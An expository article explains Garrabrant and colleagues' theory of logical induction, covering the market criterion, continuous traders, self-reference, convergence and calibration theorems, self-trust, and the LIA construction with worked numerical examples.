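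The gain is always d², so a gap that stays at 20 cents yields a dollar every 25 days, and the trader exploits the market. If the reasoner shrinks the gap to 1/n dollars on day n, this trader's total gains stay below $1.65, and it does not exploit the market. But another trader can place an order n times as large on day n. It gains 1/n dollars that day, and its total gains, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, grow without limit. The criterion requires that no efficient trader exploit the market, so a gap of 1/n dollars is still too wide.

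### Why orders must be continuous

The permitted formulas are all continuous, so a small enough change in the prices makes only a small change in the order. They can't express the instruction "buy one share if the price is below 50 cents, otherwise sell one", because that order jumps from +1 to −1 at 50 cents.

The reason is that some sentences are about the market itself. A market is a computation, so arithmetic can describe its prices, and Gödel's method can produce a sentence equivalent to "the price of this sentence on day n is below 50 cents". If the reasoner prices it at 30 cents that day, it is true and a share is worth $1, but if she prices it at 70 cents, it is false and a share is worth nothing.

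Suppose a trader could give the forbidden instruction. Below 50 cents, it would buy a share worth $1 and gain more than 50 cents. At 50 cents or above, it would sell a share worth nothing and gain at least 50 cents. It could repeat this with a new sentence each time it confirmed that the last one was settled, so it would never have more than $1 at stake and would gain without limit. No computable market over PA could then satisfy the criterion.

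A trader can instead buy 0.5 − p shares when the price is p dollars, so that its trades shrink as the price nears 50 cents. At 30 cents it buys 0.2 shares, each worth 70 cents more than it paid, and gains 14 cents. At 70 cents it sells 0.2 shares and also gains 14 cents. At 49 cents it gains about half a cent. At exactly 50 cents it places no order, so that price is safe for the reasoner.

This works for any continuous order in a single sentence. If the trader buys at some price and sells at another, its order must pass through zero in between, and the reasoner can set the price there. If it buys at every price, she can charge $1, at which no buyer profits in any world. If it sells at every price, she can set the price at $0. When an order depends on the prices of many sentences, the algorithm finds a safe combination of prices using Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a many-dimensional version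 of the same idea.

Garrabrant and colleagues interpret continuity as a limit on how precisely a trader can observe prices. This restricts traders only slightly. For example, instead of buying a whole share whenever the price is below 45 cents, a trader can buy a whole share at 40 cents or less, half a share at 42.5 cents and nothing at 45 cents or more. The paper's proofs use gradual traders like this one, although abrupt ones are easier to describe.

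With abrupt traders excluded, a logical inductor can price these sentences sensibly. Suppose the nth sentence in an endless sequence says that its own price on day n is below 80 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the prices approach 80 cents, and that the same holds for any rational threshold between $0 and $1. The price ends up so close to the threshold that no efficient trader can reliably tell which side it is on.

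"Logical Induction" illustrates self-reference with a friend who can read your probabilities with a brain scanner. The friend asks how likely it is that at 10 a.m. tomorrow you will give this very claim a probability below 80%. If you become confident that you will, your probability is high, so the claim is false. If you become confident that you won't, your probability is low, so the claim is true. Your probability can only settle so close to 80% that you can't tell whether the scanner will show a number below it.

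Continuity is the only approach that Garrabrant and colleagues work out in full, but they think others may be possible. Under a weaker form of continuity, traders might state a range of trades they would accept at each price. Or, instead of seeing prices, traders might see true-or-false verdicts drawn at random with the reasoner's probabilities. Garrabrant and colleagues still argue that something like continuity is necessary for a market to have accurate beliefs about itself.

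### Changing the time limit

Polynomial time is the least essential of the choices. Garrabrant and colleagues chose it because combining polynomial-time programs usually produces another polynomial-time program, which is convenient for proofs. They write that their framework is "not wedded to this definition", and *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* calls polynomial time "not crucial to the definition". If only traders that run in about n² steps counted, the criterion would be easier to meet, and the reasoner could miss more patterns and compute her prices faster. A more generous limit would have the opposite effect.

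But some limit on running time is necessary, because continuity does not stop a trader with enough time to run the market's own program. Such a trader could compute in advance that today's price for the self-referential sentence will be 47 cents, and order one share. An order of fixed size does not depend on the prices, so it is continuous, and the trader wins in the same way as the abrupt one.

It follows that every computable market over PA can be exploited by some computable trader. A logical inductor over PA must also need more than polynomial time to compute its prices, since otherwise an efficient trader could run its program and exploit it. It has to be slower than each of the traders it defends against, which seems reasonable, since it has to take all of them into account.

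### Dropping the limit on losses

Suppose the definition of exploitation set no limit on a trader's losses. Let A be a sentence that PA never settles, and suppose the reasoner always prices it at 50 cents. After n days, a trader that buys one share a day is n/2 dollars ahead in the worlds where A is true and n/2 dollars behind in the worlds where A is false. The deductive process never rules out either kind of world, so the trader's possible gains grow without bound and it would count as exploiting the market.

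Under the actual definition this trader does not exploit the market, because its possible losses have no limit. If the definition did not require limited losses, the trader would exploit the market, and no market could pass, whatever prices the reasoner set. Each day, the buyer's gain if A is true and a seller's gain if A is false add up to exactly $1, so over time at least one of the two traders gains without limit in some world. The reasoner can be uncertain about a sentence only because of the condition on losses.

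It also excludes some traders that make money every time they close a position. Suppose the price of a sentence keeps swinging up and down. A trader buys 10 shares at the low price and sells them at the high price, then does the same with 100 shares, then with 1,000, and so on. Each round is profitable, but the amount the trader could lose before each sale grows without limit. A trader that uses the same strategy but never holds more than one share does exploit this market.

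The limit can be any finite sum, such as $1 or $1 trillion, and may differ between traders. Traders don't start with a budget, and they don't have to be given their limits in advance.

### Counting only payouts

If the criterion counted only money that changes hands, with $1 paid on each share when a proof appears, a reasoner could give any probabilities she liked to sentences that PA never settles, because no trader would ever collect on them. The trader who bought A and B for $5 would have lost the money. Garrabrant and colleagues use this picture of payouts to introduce the idea, but they call it "illustrative but incomplete".

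Judging traders by payouts would also allow a reasoner to let the price of an unsettled sentence sink to zero. A trader could buy one share when the price is at most 50 cents, another when it is at most 25 cents, another when it is at most 12.5 cents, and so on. It would spend at most $1 in total and could accumulate any number of shares. Since the deductive process never refutes the sentence, there is always some world in which it is true, and in that world the trader's net worth grows without limit.

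The trader therefore exploits the market, even though it is never paid and remains up to a dollar behind in the worlds where the sentence is false. Unlike a Dutch book, exploitation doesn't require a guaranteed profit. If it required the gains to grow in every remaining world, this case wouldn't count as exploitation either.

The worlds that count on a given day also include those that are inconsistent with PA but that the deductive process has not yet ruled out. Suppose a trader buys a share of a different theorem each day for 50 cents, and the proof of the nth theorem appears on day 2ⁿ. By day 30, the process has released four of the proofs, so the trader has gained $2 on those theorems, but it could still lose $13 on the other 26. Its possible net loss is $11, and this keeps growing because the proofs fall further behind the purchases.

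To exploit the market, the trader has to buy one theorem, wait for its proof, and only then buy the next. If only worlds consistent with PA counted, every theorem would be worth $1 on the day of purchase, and the trader would not have to wait. But then no program could calculate what the trader's holdings might be worth, because identifying those worlds would require knowing in advance everything that PA proves.

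## What follows from the criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues use this one condition to prove theorems about every logical inductor, whatever algorithm produces its prices. In each proof, they assume that a market lacks some good property and describe a trader that profits from the lack. If the trader is efficiently computable and exploits the market, the market is not a logical inductor, so every logical inductor must have the property. Cryptographers use a similar argument when they show how to turn any attack on a cipher into a solution to a problem they believe is hard.

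### Prices settle down

Suppose the price of a sentence A never converges. Then the price must be below some level on infinitely many days and above some higher level on infinitely many days. Say the levels are 40 cents and 60 cents.

A trader can buy one share when the price is below 40 cents, sell it when the price is above 60 cents, and repeat. It gains at least 20 cents a round and never holds more than one share. To make its orders continuous, it starts buying when the price drops below 45 cents and has a whole share by 40 cents, then starts selling above 55 cents and has sold everything by 60 cents.

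This gradual trader always buys at least 5 cents below the midpoint of 50 cents and always sells at least 5 cents above it. Its net worth in any world is therefore at least

−$0.50 + $0.05 × (total shares bought and sold so far).

The 50 cents allows for the share the trader may be holding, which could turn out to be worthless. The trader goes from zero shares to one and back infinitely often, so the total keeps growing and its net worth rises without limit in every world. Its order for day n only repeats the same short instruction for each earlier day, so a program can write it quickly. The trader therefore exploits the market, so the price of every sentence in a logical inductor must converge.

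The theorem does not limit how long a price can take to settle. A logical inductor's price for A can swing between 10 cents and 90 cents for a billion years before it settles.

### The limit prices obey the laws of probability

P∞(A) denotes the limit price of a sentence A. A 1964 theorem of Gaifman implies that limit prices define a probability distribution over the complete consistent theories if they meet three conditions. Every provable sentence must have limit price 1, every refutable sentence must have limit price 0, and P∞(A or B) must equal P∞(A) + P∞(B) whenever PA proves that A and B are not both true.

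Suppose that PA proves A but A's limit price is below 95 cents. After some day s, the deductive process has released A, or sentences that imply it, and the price stays below 95 cents. A trader that waits until day s and then buys one share a day gains at least 5 cents a day without risk, because each share is already worth $1 in every remaining world. The trader doesn't have to find s, because s can be written into its code. If PA refutes A and A's limit price is above zero, a trader can profit in the same way by selling shares.

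For the third condition, suppose that A and B exclude each other and have limit prices of 40 and 30 cents, while "A or B" has a limit price of 60 cents. A trader waits until the prices are close to these limits and PA's proof that A and B exclude each other has appeared. Each day after that, it buys a share of "A or B" for about 60 cents and sells a share each of A and B for about 70 cents in total. In every remaining world, the share it bought is worth what it owes on the two it sold, so it keeps about 10 cents a day. If "A or B" has a limit price above 70 cents instead, the trader makes the opposite trades.

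The limit prices P∞ obey the laws of probability, even on sentences that PA neither proves nor disproves, so they are the beliefs of a coherent, logically omniscient reasoner. For example, if PA proves that A implies B, then P∞(A) ≤ P∞(B), whether or not PA decides A or B.

The prices may still be incoherent on any particular day. Demski's 2012 algorithm already had coherence in the limit. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that even a reasoner who gives every sentence probability 0 until she sees a proof, and then raises it to 1, ends up certain of every theorem. It is much harder to give theorems high probabilities before seeing their proofs.

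### Believing theorems before their proofs

Suppose a program, prg, outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, but its running time grows extremely fast and PA cannot prove that its output is always one of these values. PA can still prove "prg(n) is 0, 1 or 2" for each particular n, because a record of the program's run on n gives a proof. These proofs quickly become enormous, but the sentences are easy to write down because each one needs only the program's code and the number n.

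Garrabrant and colleagues call the following result provability induction. If an efficient program can list a sequence of theorems A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on, then Pₙ(Aₙ) approaches 1 as n grows, however long the proofs are. If the listed sentences are all refutable, Pₙ(Aₙ) approaches 0.

To see why, suppose that Pₙ(Aₙ) is below 90 cents on infinitely many days. A trader buys a share of Aₙ on one such day, waits for its proof, and then looks for the next such day. It gains at least 10 cents each time. The trader never has more than one unsettled share, so it never risks more than 90 cents. Its gains have no limit because it can repeat this forever.

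The trader has to detect when a proof has appeared, but running the deductive process might take much more than polynomial time. So on day n the trader spends at most n steps checking each earlier day's output, and treats a share as unsettled until one of these checks finds a proof. It may detect a proof long after the proof appears, but it eventually detects every one and never mistakes an unsettled sentence for a settled one. The delay doesn't matter, because the definition of exploitation sets no deadline for the gains.

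If the proof of the nth sentence about prg appears on day 2ⁿ, the proof of the 50th takes more than a quadrillion days to appear. A reasoner who has learned the pattern by day 50 is confident of the 50th sentence that day. Garrabrant and colleagues compare her to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who received many unproved formulas from Srinivasa Ramanujan. In their version of the story, Hardy verifies enough of the claims to start trusting later ones that he cannot prove.

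Comparing the nth sentence with the nth day is an arbitrary choice. An efficient program can also list only the sentences A₁, A₄, A₉ and so on, so the theorem implies that the price of the n²th sentence on day n approaches $1 too. Another theorem shows that, for large n, the price of Aₙ is close to $1 on day n and on every later day.

### "Timely" has no rate

In *Logical Induction*, a market assigns Aₙ the probability pₙ "in a timely manner" if for every ε > 0 there is a day N such that |Pₙ(Aₙ) − pₙ| < ε for all n > N.

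The definition puts no limit on N. A logical inductor may price the first 10¹⁰⁰ sentences about prg at zero, each on its own day, and still count as learning the pattern "in a timely manner". The theorem doesn't guarantee a sensible price for a particular sentence, such as "prg(7) is 0, 1 or 2", on any day up to and including the day its proof appears.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing a market's prices on finitely many days never affects whether it is a logical inductor. You could set every price to zero on day 23 and the market would still qualify. So nobody can tell whether a market is a logical inductor from finitely many days of prices alone.

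Provability induction also applies only to the individual sentences. The general claim that prg outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input is true, but PA doesn't prove it, so its limit price stays below $1 even though each instance has a limit price of $1. Gaifman's requirement would rule out this gap, but logical inductors don't satisfy it.

### Relations between uncertain claims

The reasoner may be sure that prg(n) is 0, 1 or 2 without knowing which. Since exactly one of the sentences "prg(n) = 0", "prg(n) = 1" and "prg(n) = 2" is true, the sum of their prices on day n must approach $1 as n grows. If the sum were $1.10 infinitely often, a trader could sell one share of each on those days for $1.10 and later owe exactly $1.

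A logical inductor's prices also come to satisfy any linear constraint between sentences that an efficient program can write down. Suppose that exactly three sentences in each group of seven are true, but it is hard to tell which three. The sum of the seven prices in the nth group on day n will approach $3 as n grows. Or suppose that a program, prg, outputs 0 on input n whenever a second program, helper, reports an error on n. Then the price of "prg(n) = 0" will be at least as high as the price of "helper(n) reports an error", up to a gap that vanishes as n grows.

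The reasoner may still not know which three of the seven are true, because her prices can satisfy every constraint while each price is far from 0 and from 1.

### Digits that look random

Garrabrant and colleagues use digits of pi at positions that grow too fast for anyone to calculate the digits in time. The nth sentence is "the Ack(n, n)th digit of pi is a 7", where Ack is the Ackermann function, which eventually outgrows every tower of exponents of fixed height. A reasoner who can't predict these digits should give each sentence a probability of about 10% until she can calculate the digit.

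To state this as a theorem, they had to define what it means for true and false sentences to look random to a reasoner with limited time. They use weightings, which give every sentence in a sequence a weight between 0 and 1 such that the total weight grows without limit. If all the weights are 0 or 1, the weighting simply picks out an infinite subsequence. Now let tᵢ be 1 if PA proves the ith sentence and 0 if PA refutes it. The sequence is pseudorandom with frequency p if

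(w₁t₁ + w₂t₂ + … + wₙtₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

approaches p for every weighting that an efficient program can write in the traders' formula language. The weights can therefore depend on the prices, as long as they do so continuously. Put simply, no efficient method can pick out a subsequence in which the share of true sentences is anything other than p.

If a sequence that an efficient program can list is pseudorandom with frequency p, then Pₙ(Aₙ) approaches p. Suppose instead that p is 10% and the price is below 8 cents infinitely often. A trader can buy whenever the price is below 9 cents, buying more as it falls towards 8, and never hold more than one unsettled share in total. The trader cannot predict which digits are 7s, but the sizes of its purchases are one of the weightings in the definition, so about a tenth of the shares it buys will pay $1. Its shares therefore pay about 10 cents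 each on average and cost less than 9 cents each. Its unsettled shares never cost more than $1 in total, so its possible losses are limited and its gains are not.

Provability induction is a special case of this theorem. In a sequence of theorems, the share of true sentences is 100% under every weighting, so the sequence is pseudorandom with frequency 1.

The theorem doesn't show that the digits of pi are pseudorandom in this sense. Nobody has even proved that a tenth of pi's digits are 7s in the long run. If an efficient method for predicting the Ackermann digits exists, a logical inductor has to learn to use it, and the inductor's prices will not stay near 10%. In any case, each price eventually leaves 10%, because the deductive process settles every digit and the price then converges to $0 or $1.

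### Calibration that can look terrible

Garrabrant and colleagues state precisely in what sense a logical inductor is calibrated. Take an endless sequence of sentences that PA settles and that an efficient program can list, and consider only those whose prices, each on its own day, are between two numbers a and b. If there are infinitely many of them and the share that is true converges, then it converges to a number between a and b. If the share never converges, it still comes back arbitrarily close to that range infinitely often. (Sentences priced near the edges of the range count only partially.)

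The weaker guarantee is needed because some sequences work like the coins in the paper on unbounded delays. In one such sequence, the first sentence is "the Ack(1, 1)th digit of pi is even". The next 10 sentences all make the same claim about the Ack(2, 2)th digit, the next 100 about the Ack(3, 3)th digit, and so on.

A reasoner who can't predict the digits should give every sentence a probability of about 50%. After the tenth cluster there have been 1,111,111,111 sentences, a billion of them in that cluster. If its digit is even, at least 90% of the sentences she rated at 50% are true. After a later cluster with an odd digit, the share is below 10%. Her record therefore looks terrible except on the rare days when the share crosses 50%.

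The guarantee holds in this case, since the share passes through 50% infinitely often. Her individual prices are also right. The clusters don't meet the definition of pseudorandomness above, because the share of true sentences has no limit. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore prove a stronger theorem using only weightings that put a bounded amount of weight on the sentences between day n and a much later day, such as day 100n. No single cluster can dominate such a weighting. If the digits are unpredictable, half the weight falls on true sentences in the long run, and the theorem implies that the reasoner's prices approach 50 cents.

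Good calibration is not a strong property, because a forecaster can fake it. Suppose she gives a probability of 80% to 1,000 claims, of which only 600 are true. She can repair her record by also giving 80% to 1,000 claims she knows are true, since 1,600 of the 2,000 claims, or 80%, are then true.

A further theorem makes this kind of cheating harder. For any weighting of the kind used to define pseudorandomness, the weighted average gap between price and truth must come back arbitrarily close to zero infinitely often, and if it converges, it must converge to zero. If an efficient program can pick out the padding, it identifies a group of claims priced 20 cents too low, and a logical inductor cannot keep underpricing them by that much on average.

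The average gap is certain to converge only with good feedback, meaning that a polynomial-time program can find out how each chosen sentence turned out before the reasoner has to price the next one. In slides from 2016, Garrabrant and colleagues say that a rational gambler needs calibration less than one might think. As far as they could tell, she can avoid exploitation if she is calibrated on bets that settle quickly enough.

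### Sentences that no proof will settle

By the non-dogmatism theorem, if PA neither proves nor refutes a sentence, the sentence's limit price is strictly between $0 and $1. The proof uses a trader that buys another share each time the price halves. The theorem applies only to the limit, so the reasoner can still price an independent sentence at $0 on any finite number of days.

Every sentence that PA doesn't refute has a limit price of at least C × 2⁻ᵏ, where k is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the sentence and C > 0 is the same constant for all sentences. This minimum is higher for simple sentences than for complicated ones, although C can be extremely small.

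It is harder to give a whole theory a probability above zero than to give one to a single sentence. ZFC, the standard theory of sets, has infinitely many axioms. If a reasoner gave each of them a probability of one half, independently of the others, the probability that they were all true would be zero, and no evidence could raise it. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a reasoner that meets the criterion avoids this problem. If a program can list the axioms, and together they are consistent with the theory that the reasoner already relies on, then the limit price of "the first n axioms are all true" never falls below some fixed number above zero, however large n is.

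This open-mindedness allows a logical inductor to predict observations as well as theorems. Add to the language an endless supply of new symbols, b₁, b₂, b₃ and so on, that the axioms don't mention. Each can stand for one bit of data from the outside world. Solomonoff's universal semimeasure, M, predicts such data by combining the predictions of all programs, with more weight on the shorter ones. The limit prices satisfy

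P∞(σ) > C × M(σ)

for every finite string of bits σ, with the same constant C > 0 for all strings. Mathematicians express this by saying that P∞ dominates M. However much data arrives, the limit prices can fall behind M by at most a fixed factor.

The reverse is false. No constant multiple of the universal semimeasure M dominates the limit prices P∞, because P∞ gives positive probability to the set of complete theories that extend PA, and M gives that set probability zero.

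But P∞, like M, is not computable. The theorem compares two ideal predictors and gives no guarantee about how well the computable prices on day n will predict that day's data.

### Learning a new axiom

In ordinary probability theory, when you learn that B is true, you replace each P(A) with the conditional probability P(A and B)/P(B). With a logical inductor's early prices, this formula can give a probability above 100%. If the inductor hasn't yet learned how "and" works, it may price "A and B" at 12 cents and B at 1 cent, which gives a conditional probability of 1,200%. Garrabrant and colleagues cap the result at 100%.

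Even so, *Logical Induction* proves that the prices conditional on a sentence B form a logical inductor over the original theory with B added as an axiom. All the theorems above therefore also apply to the conditional prices. The reasoner can also add one more axiom each day, as long as an efficient program can list them. She could therefore start with no mathematical axioms, condition on the axioms of PA one after another, and end up with a logical inductor over PA.

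If PA refutes B, the deductive process eventually releases the refutation. After that, no world is consistent with both PA and B, so no trader's possible gains can grow any further. Every market, even one with absurd prices, then counts as a logical inductor over the combined theory. The theorem therefore doesn't constrain what a reasoner should conclude from an impossible premise, such as the falsity of Fermat's Last Theorem.

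### Beliefs about its own prices

A logical inductor prices some sentences about its own prices, such as "on day n, the price of Aₙ is between 60 and 70 cents". Garrabrant and colleagues prove that this sentence's price on day n approaches $1 on the days when Aₙ's price is inside the range by more than a small margin, and $0 on the days when it is outside by more than that margin. The margin shrinks to zero as n grows.

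A trader can enforce this because its orders can depend on today's price for Aₙ. If that price is 65 cents and the sentence about it is cheap, the trader buys the sentence and collects once the deductive process confirms the calculation.

The theorem guarantees nothing for prices very close to the edge of the range, so it is consistent with the self-referential sentences whose prices approach 80 cents. The share of these sentences that are true returns arbitrarily close to 80% infinitely often. To any efficient observer, each price looks 80% likely to be just under the threshold and 20% likely not to be.

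### What Gödel and Löb rule out

Proof systems that can express statements about their own proofs have stricter limits. Gödel showed that if PA is consistent, it cannot prove "PA contains no contradiction". Martin Löb proved a more general result in 1955. PA can prove its own reliability about S, meaning "if PA proves S, then S is true", only when it also proves S.

Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's in a few steps:

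1. Suppose that PA proves "if PA proves S, then S is true".
2. Add "S is false" to PA as a new axiom. The enlarged theory proves that PA does not prove S.
3. PA fails to prove S exactly when the enlarged theory is consistent, so the enlarged theory proves its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's theorem, which applies to the enlarged theory too, only an inconsistent theory can do that.
5. So PA and "S is false" contradict each other, which means that PA proves S.

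A logical inductor over PA doesn't get around Gödel's theorem, since its limit price for "PA contains no contradiction" stays below $1. But it does learn to trust PA up to any finite length of proof. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the price on day n of "no proof of a contradiction from PA has f(n) or fewer symbols" approaches $1. PA can prove each of these sentences by checking finitely many possible proofs, so the result follows from provability induction and doesn't conflict with Gödel's theorem.

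Garrabrant and colleagues admit that this result is unimpressive by itself. A program that assumed every theory was consistent until it found a contradiction would do just as well, but it would be wrong about inconsistent theories for a very long time. With a logical inductor, if an efficient program lists inconsistent theories, the price on day n of "the nth theory is inconsistent" approaches $1, even if the shortest contradictions are far too long to find by then.

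Similar results hold for Alan Turing's halting problem. No program can decide for every program whether it will eventually stop. But if an efficient program lists only programs that stop, the price on day n of "the nth program stops" approaches $1. If it lists only programs that never stop, PA may be unable to prove this, and the reasoner may never be certain of it. She will still learn not to expect the nth one to stop within f(n) steps, for any computable f.

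### Trust in later beliefs

To state what a logical inductor believes about its future prices, Garrabrant and colleagues define an expected value. For a quantity X between 0 and 1, the expected value on day n is

Eₙ(X) = (1/n) × [Pₙ("X > 0") + Pₙ("X > 1/n") + … + Pₙ("X > (n−1)/n")].

If the reasoner is sure that X is 0.3, about 30% of these prices are $1 and the rest are $0, so the expected value is about 0.3.

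The difference between the reasoner's price for Aₙ on day n and the price she then expects it to have on a later day f(n) approaches zero as n grows. Day f(n) can be arbitrarily far away, provided that a program can compute f(n) in time polynomial in f(n). In the long run, she will not price a sentence at 30 cents while expecting to price it at 60 cents next year. She can still expect her opinion to change, as long as the possible rises and falls balance out.

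The self-trust theorem is, very roughly, that if the reasoner supposes she will later give A a probability above p, then on that supposition she gives A a probability of at least p today. For example, she may now think A is 20% likely. If you ask her to suppose that after years of further work she will think it more than 95% likely, she will give A a probability of at least 95% on that supposition.

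The rough version is false for some sentences. Suppose that A is true exactly if its own price on the later day is below 50 cents. If the reasoner learns that the later price will be 50 cents or more, she should be certain that A is false. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore replace the exact condition with a gradual one, represented by a weight w. This weight is 0 if the later price is p or less, rises smoothly to 1 as the price climbs a small distance above p, and stays at 1 from there. Their theorem is that Eₙ(1(A) × w) is at least p × Eₙ(w), up to an error that vanishes as n grows, where 1(A) is 1 if A is true and 0 if it is false. Under the gradual condition, the reasoner learns only that the later price of A is extremely close to 50 cents, and she answers "about 50%".

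This is a weaker form of the trust that Löb's theorem denies to PA, and it avoids the collapse. Löb's argument needs a proof that S is true whenever PA proves it, with no exceptions. The reasoner accepts that about one in twenty of her future 95% beliefs may be wrong, and she never learns exactly which side of a threshold a future price is on, so supposing that she will be confident of S does not give her a proof of S. In their 2016 slides, Garrabrant and colleagues say that one of the theory's main lessons is that a reasoner can examine and trust her own beliefs without paradox.

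The theorem may not constrain what the reasoner would conclude if a very unlikely supposition came true. As her expected value for w shrinks towards zero, both sides of the inequality shrink with it, and the error may be larger than either side. The guarantee also covers only her opinion of her later prices in the same market, so a machine deciding whether to trust a successor with a different design would need another theorem.

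## The algorithm that meets the criterion, and the lack of finite-time guarantees

The theorems about logical inductors would be vacuously true if no market met the criterion. Garrabrant and colleagues construct one that does. Given any deductive process, their algorithm, LIA, computes a list of prices each day, and they prove that no efficient trader can exploit the resulting market. LIA combines three programs: a market maker that sets prices against a single trader, a budgeter that limits what a trader can lose, and a trading firm that merges all efficient traders into one.

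### Prices that one trader cannot beat

On day n the market maker receives a trader's order formulas and all earlier prices. It must publish prices at which that day's orders gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in any world.

The proof that such prices exist uses a function that takes any list of prices, adds to each price the number of shares the trader would order at those prices, and cuts the result off at $0 and $1. The trader's orders are continuous, so this function is too, and Brouwer's theorem implies that it leaves at least one list of prices unchanged. At those prices, the trader can buy only sentences that already cost $1 and sell only sentences that already cost $0. Nobody gains by buying at $1 or selling at $0, so the trader gains nothing in any world.

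Brouwer's theorem does not provide a way to find these prices, and repeating the adjustment may not find them either. Suppose A and B cost p and q dollars, and the trader orders q − 0.5 shares of A and 0.5 − p shares of B. The adjustment does not change the prices when both are 50 cents. But if both start at 60 cents, they move to 70 and 50, then 70 and 30, then 50 and 10, and eventually circle the edges of the allowed range forever.

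The market maker therefore searches by brute force, going through all possible lists of rational prices until it finds one at which the day's orders gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars. The search must end because the trader's gain is at most zero at the unchanged list and changes continuously with the prices, so some rational list close by keeps the gain within 2⁻ⁿ dollars. Checking a list takes finitely many steps because the day's orders involve finitely many sentences.

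Suppose there is one sentence, A, and one trader, who orders 0.7 − p shares when the price is p dollars. The adjustment turns any price p into p + (0.7 − p), which is 70 cents, so 70 cents is the only price it leaves unchanged. Suppose also that the search tries fractions in order of increasing denominator, starting with 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 2/3 and 1/4.

| Day | Most the trader may gain | First price that passes | Shares ordered | Gain if A is true | Gain if A is false |
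|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50¢ | $1 | −0.3 | 0 | +30¢ |
| 2 and 3 | 25¢, then 12.5¢ | 50¢ | 0.2 | +10¢ a day | −10¢ a day |
| 4 to 6 | 6.3¢, falling to 1.6¢ | 66.7¢ | 0.033 | +1.1¢ a day | −2.2¢ a day |
| 7 onwards | 0.8¢ and falling | 70¢ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The trader finishes about 23 cents ahead if A is true and 3 cents ahead if it is false. In general, the daily limits of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to less than $1, so the trader's total gain never reaches $1 in any world.

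This market maker is not yet a logical inductor. If PA proves A, the price of A should rise to $1, but the market maker keeps it at 70 cents, so a different trader could buy a share every day and gain 30 cents each time.

### Capping each trader's losses

The market maker could defend against all efficient traders at once if it faced a single trader whose orders were the sum of theirs. But in a simple sum, one trader's unlimited losses might cancel out another's unlimited gains and so hide an exploiter.

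The budgeter prevents this by giving each trader a fixed budget. Suppose the budget is $1 and the trader buys a share of A for 60 cents on day 1. If A is false, the trader has 40 cents left. On day 2 it orders two shares of B at 50 cents each, which could lose $1. The budgeter scales this order down to 0.8 shares, so the trader can lose at most its last 40 cents. If the deductive process has released A by then, A is true in every remaining world. The trader therefore has $1.40 in all of them, and the budgeter allows the whole order.

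The budgeter also tracks what the trader would have lost without any scaling. If that loss reaches the budget in any world not yet ruled out, the budgeter blocks all of the trader's later orders. In the example without a proof of A, the unscaled orders would have lost $1.60 if both sentences were false, so the budgeter blocks every order from day 3 on. With a budget of $2, it would have let both orders through unchanged.

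A trader that exploits the market has bounded losses, so a large enough budget never restricts its trades. The size needed isn't known in advance, so the firm includes a copy of every trader at each budget of $1, $2, $3 and so on.

### One firm for all traders

The trading firm needs a list of all efficiently computable traders, but no program can always decide whether another program runs in polynomial time. Garrabrant and colleagues use a standard trick: they list every pair of a program and a polynomial, and on day n they run the program for only as many steps as the polynomial allows. If it produces valid orders in time, the firm uses them. Otherwise that trader orders nothing. The resulting list contains all the efficient traders and no others.

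Trader number k joins the firm on day k. The firm multiplies the orders from that trader's account with a budget of b dollars by a weight of 2⁻⁽ᵏ⁺ᵇ⁾. For example, trader 3's $2 account has a weight of 1/32. The firm can add up the orders from infinitely many accounts because it can calculate the most each trader could have lost so far, and a trader's accounts with budgets above that amount all place identical orders before weighting.

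If every account lost its whole budget, the weighted losses would total exactly $2. The firm therefore makes at least any one account's gains times its fixed positive weight, minus $2. So if any account gains without limit, the firm does too. If any efficient trader exploits the market, the firm also exploits it.

On each day, LIA gives the firm's orders to the market maker and publishes the prices that come back. The firm can place its orders before the prices exist because the orders are formulas that take the prices as inputs. The market maker keeps the firm's total gain below $1, so the firm doesn't exploit the market, and therefore no efficient trader does. This proves that every deductive process has a computable logical inductor.

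The market maker does not use proofs, so the deductive process affects the prices only through the budgeter, which stops counting a trader's losses in worlds that a proof has ruled out. Suppose that PA has proved A and that only two accounts are trading it. Trader 1, with a $1 budget and a weight of 1/4, orders 0.7 − p shares. Trader 4, with a $1 budget and a weight of 1/32, buys one share every day. Their weighted orders cancel at 82.5 cents, so the market maker sets the price at about that level. Trader 4 then gains 17.5 cents a day in every remaining world, and trader 1 loses about 2.2 cents a day. After about 46 days, trader 1 has used up its budget and its account closes. Only trader 4 is left, and it buys at any price, so the price goes to $1.

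A later result suggests that the algorithm is close to the general case. *Markets are Universal for Logical Induction*, a post on an online forum for alignment research, argues that for any logical inductor, some prediction market containing all polynomial-time traders and one additional trader gives the same prices. The inductor need not run such a market itself. These markets can differ only in how they set budgets and, above all, in which additional trader they include.

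*The set of Logical Inductors is not Convex* shows that the average of two logical inductors can fail to be a logical inductor. Consider sentences of the form "the first inductor's price for this sentence today is below 50 cents". The first inductor's prices for these sentences approach 50 cents. A second inductor, built from traders that have enough time to compute the first one's prices, will learn to price the true sentences near $1 and the false ones near $0. The average price is therefore near 75 cents for true sentences and 25 cents for false ones. A trader who buys whenever the average is above 50 cents and sells whenever it is below can gain about 25 cents each time.

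### How long it takes

Garrabrant and colleagues give no estimate of LIA's running time or of how fast its prices converge. They write that the running time is underspecified because it depends on the order in which the firm lists the traders and the market maker lists the rational numbers. In the example with one sentence, a search that tried 7/10 first would have found the right price on day 1.

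However, no ordering would make the algorithm practical. If the firm's orders involve only 100 sentences, and the market maker tries only whole numbers of cents, there are more than 10²⁰⁰ price lists to search, and the market maker must check each one against up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of truth values.

The criterion puts no limit on how long a day is. *logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes* sketches a proof that if a logical inductor defends against polynomial-time traders, its prices on days 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, where the nth entry is 2^(2ⁿ), form a market that defends even against exponential-time traders. An exponential-time trader writes its nth order for this sparser market in time exponential in n, which is well within the time a polynomial-time trader has on day 2^(2ⁿ). So saying that a reasoner learns something "by day n" doesn't tell us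 how many hours or computing steps it takes unless we also know how the market's running time grows.

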